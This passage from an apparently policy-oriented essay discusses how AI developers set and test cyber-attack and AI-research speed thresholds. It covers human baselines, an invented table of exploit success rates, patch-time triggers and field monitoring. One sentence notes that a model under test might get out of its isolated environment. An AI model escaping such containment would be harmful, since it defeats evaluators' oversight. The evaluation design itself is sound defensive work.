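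Anthropic (2026) explained in an update to its list of policy changes that the threshold means twice the progress, not twice the productivity of researchers. According to the policy, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double progress. A trial in which researchers finished tasks in half the time would therefore not be enough to show that a model had reached the threshold.

The rate of progress is hard to measure. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The current version is also hard to apply, because METR's October estimate of progress at Anthropic was at the threshold, with a wide interval on both sides. METR's baseline may also differ from the one that Anthropic's policy requires.

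All the speed thresholds in the table concern AI research, perhaps partly because companies can observe their own research but not the work of criminals. Google says it has to allow for attackers who put much more effort into getting results from a model than its evaluators do, but it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore use its own research progress as evidence.

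Developers could still set a speed threshold for cyberattacks, based on how long skilled people take with and without the model. They would have to measure both times in controlled tests.

### Choosing the tasks and the comparison

Evaluators can avoid much of the contamination problem by using flaws disclosed after a model's training ends, as OpenAI tried to do with its set of 20. But a set of recent flaws will be small. If a model exploits eight of 20 flaws with one attempt at each, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Evaluators could add new flaws every few months and run older models on them too, so that every model is tested on the same flaws. They would also have to prevent the models from looking up published exploits during the test.

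The Frontier Model Forum recommends writing detailed attack scenarios and looking for the bottlenecks where AI could help attackers most, which may not be exploit writing. Sperisen and colleagues propose including people who actively defend the network, which would fill another important gap.

Evaluators should also measure how long people take to exploit the same flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed this comparison with human speed, and CVE-Genie's results lacked it. The evidence on time horizons suggests that some of these people should specialise in the product under attack, and that the results should include people who fail.

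A model's measured effect depends on the baseline. Google's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI, which gives the model's total effect. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how much it adds to what attackers can already download. If a free model already cuts an expert's time from ten days to two, and a new model cuts it to one, the new model saves nine days in total but only one day more than the free model. Google considers other publicly available models when deciding whether the risk of a release is acceptable.

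Testing with fewer safeguards creates risks of its own, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Evaluators need to isolate the test environment and check that the model can't get out of it.

### Reporting time, cost and failure

Suppose evaluators choose 100 recently disclosed flaws. Skilled teams try to exploit them with conventional tools, with the best model that anyone can download, or with a new model. This table gives invented results:

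| Time limit for each flaw | Conventional tools | Best downloadable model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 day | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| 3 days | 10 | 22 | 40 |
| 10 days | 40 | 44 | 48 |

With a ten-day limit, the new model seems to add little, since the teams exploit 48 flaws instead of 44. With a three-day limit, the teams exploit nearly twice as many flaws with the new model as with the downloadable one, and four times as many as with conventional tools. The table also includes failures, which an average time for successful attempts would leave out. Even with the new model and ten days, the teams failed on 52 of the 100 flaws.

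Lyptus's results suggest that the same report should cover both small and large budgets, since the budget can change a score as much as the model does. Small budgets keep the test informative as models improve, and large ones indicate what a well-funded attacker could do. For each budget, the report should include the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

Such a test would be expensive, since a complete trial with conventional tools could take up to 1,000 team-days for 100 flaws. Evaluators could save money by timing people on a random sample of the flaws and testing the models alone on all of them, but the test would then no longer measure how much the new model helps a skilled team.

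### Triggers based on defenders' response times

A developer could decide when to add safeguards based on how long defenders need to fix flaws, which can't be worked out from a success rate of 40%. CISA requires US federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days, so the three-day row matters most to those agencies.

A developer might decide to restrict a model if it lets skilled teams exploit at least ten more flaws per 100 within three days than the best downloadable model does. In the example the difference is 18, so the developer would restrict it. The threshold of ten is a judgement about acceptable risk. Companies that patch more slowly would need to look at time limits longer than three days.

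For flaws that attackers exploit before disclosure, the vendor's speed matters more. Mosk cites research by Jibunoh and colleagues, who found that such flaws remain unpatched for a median of nine days and a mean of 34 days after someone detects an attack. This large gap suggests that a trigger based only on the typical vendor would leave slow vendors' users exposed.

The warning also has to come early enough for defenders to act. At AISI's February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, cyber time horizons grow by about a third in 58 days, the time PHP's maintainers took to release their October patches. If a model with a 12-hour time horizon would be dangerous, and defenders need 58 days to prepare, the warning should come when models reach a time horizon of about nine hours.

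That calculation assumes steady progress, but capability often rises suddenly when a company finishes a new model. OpenAI's models nearly tripled their score on the hacking exercise in three months. The safety margin should therefore be at least as large as the biggest recent jump between models. Under its framework, Google can test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress is too fast for the existing margin. Predicting the right margin is hard, and Anthropic conceded in October 2024 that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind.

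### Checking the tests against real attacks

Field monitoring can show whether these triggers are useful, provided that analysts use fixed time windows, the dates of first observed attacks and dated copies of the catalogues.

They should also report each kind of product separately, so that a change in the mix of products doesn't look like a change in attackers' speed. Garrity found that in the first half of 2026, attackers seemed to exploit security tools, developer tools, device-management platforms and desktop applications faster than other products. He suggests this is because businesses use these products widely and give them a lot of access.

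Analysts could decide in advance which changes would count as evidence and then compare the months before and after a strong model becomes freely available. AI companies could help by giving trusted investigators the dates when known attackers began using their models.

If tests repeatedly trigger restrictions and attacks don't rise even after equally strong models become freely available, developers could relax the trigger. They would first need to rule out that better defences kept attacks down, because the warnings might have led companies to patch sooner. If attackers get faster without warning from the tests, evaluators should find out which part of the attacks the tests left out.
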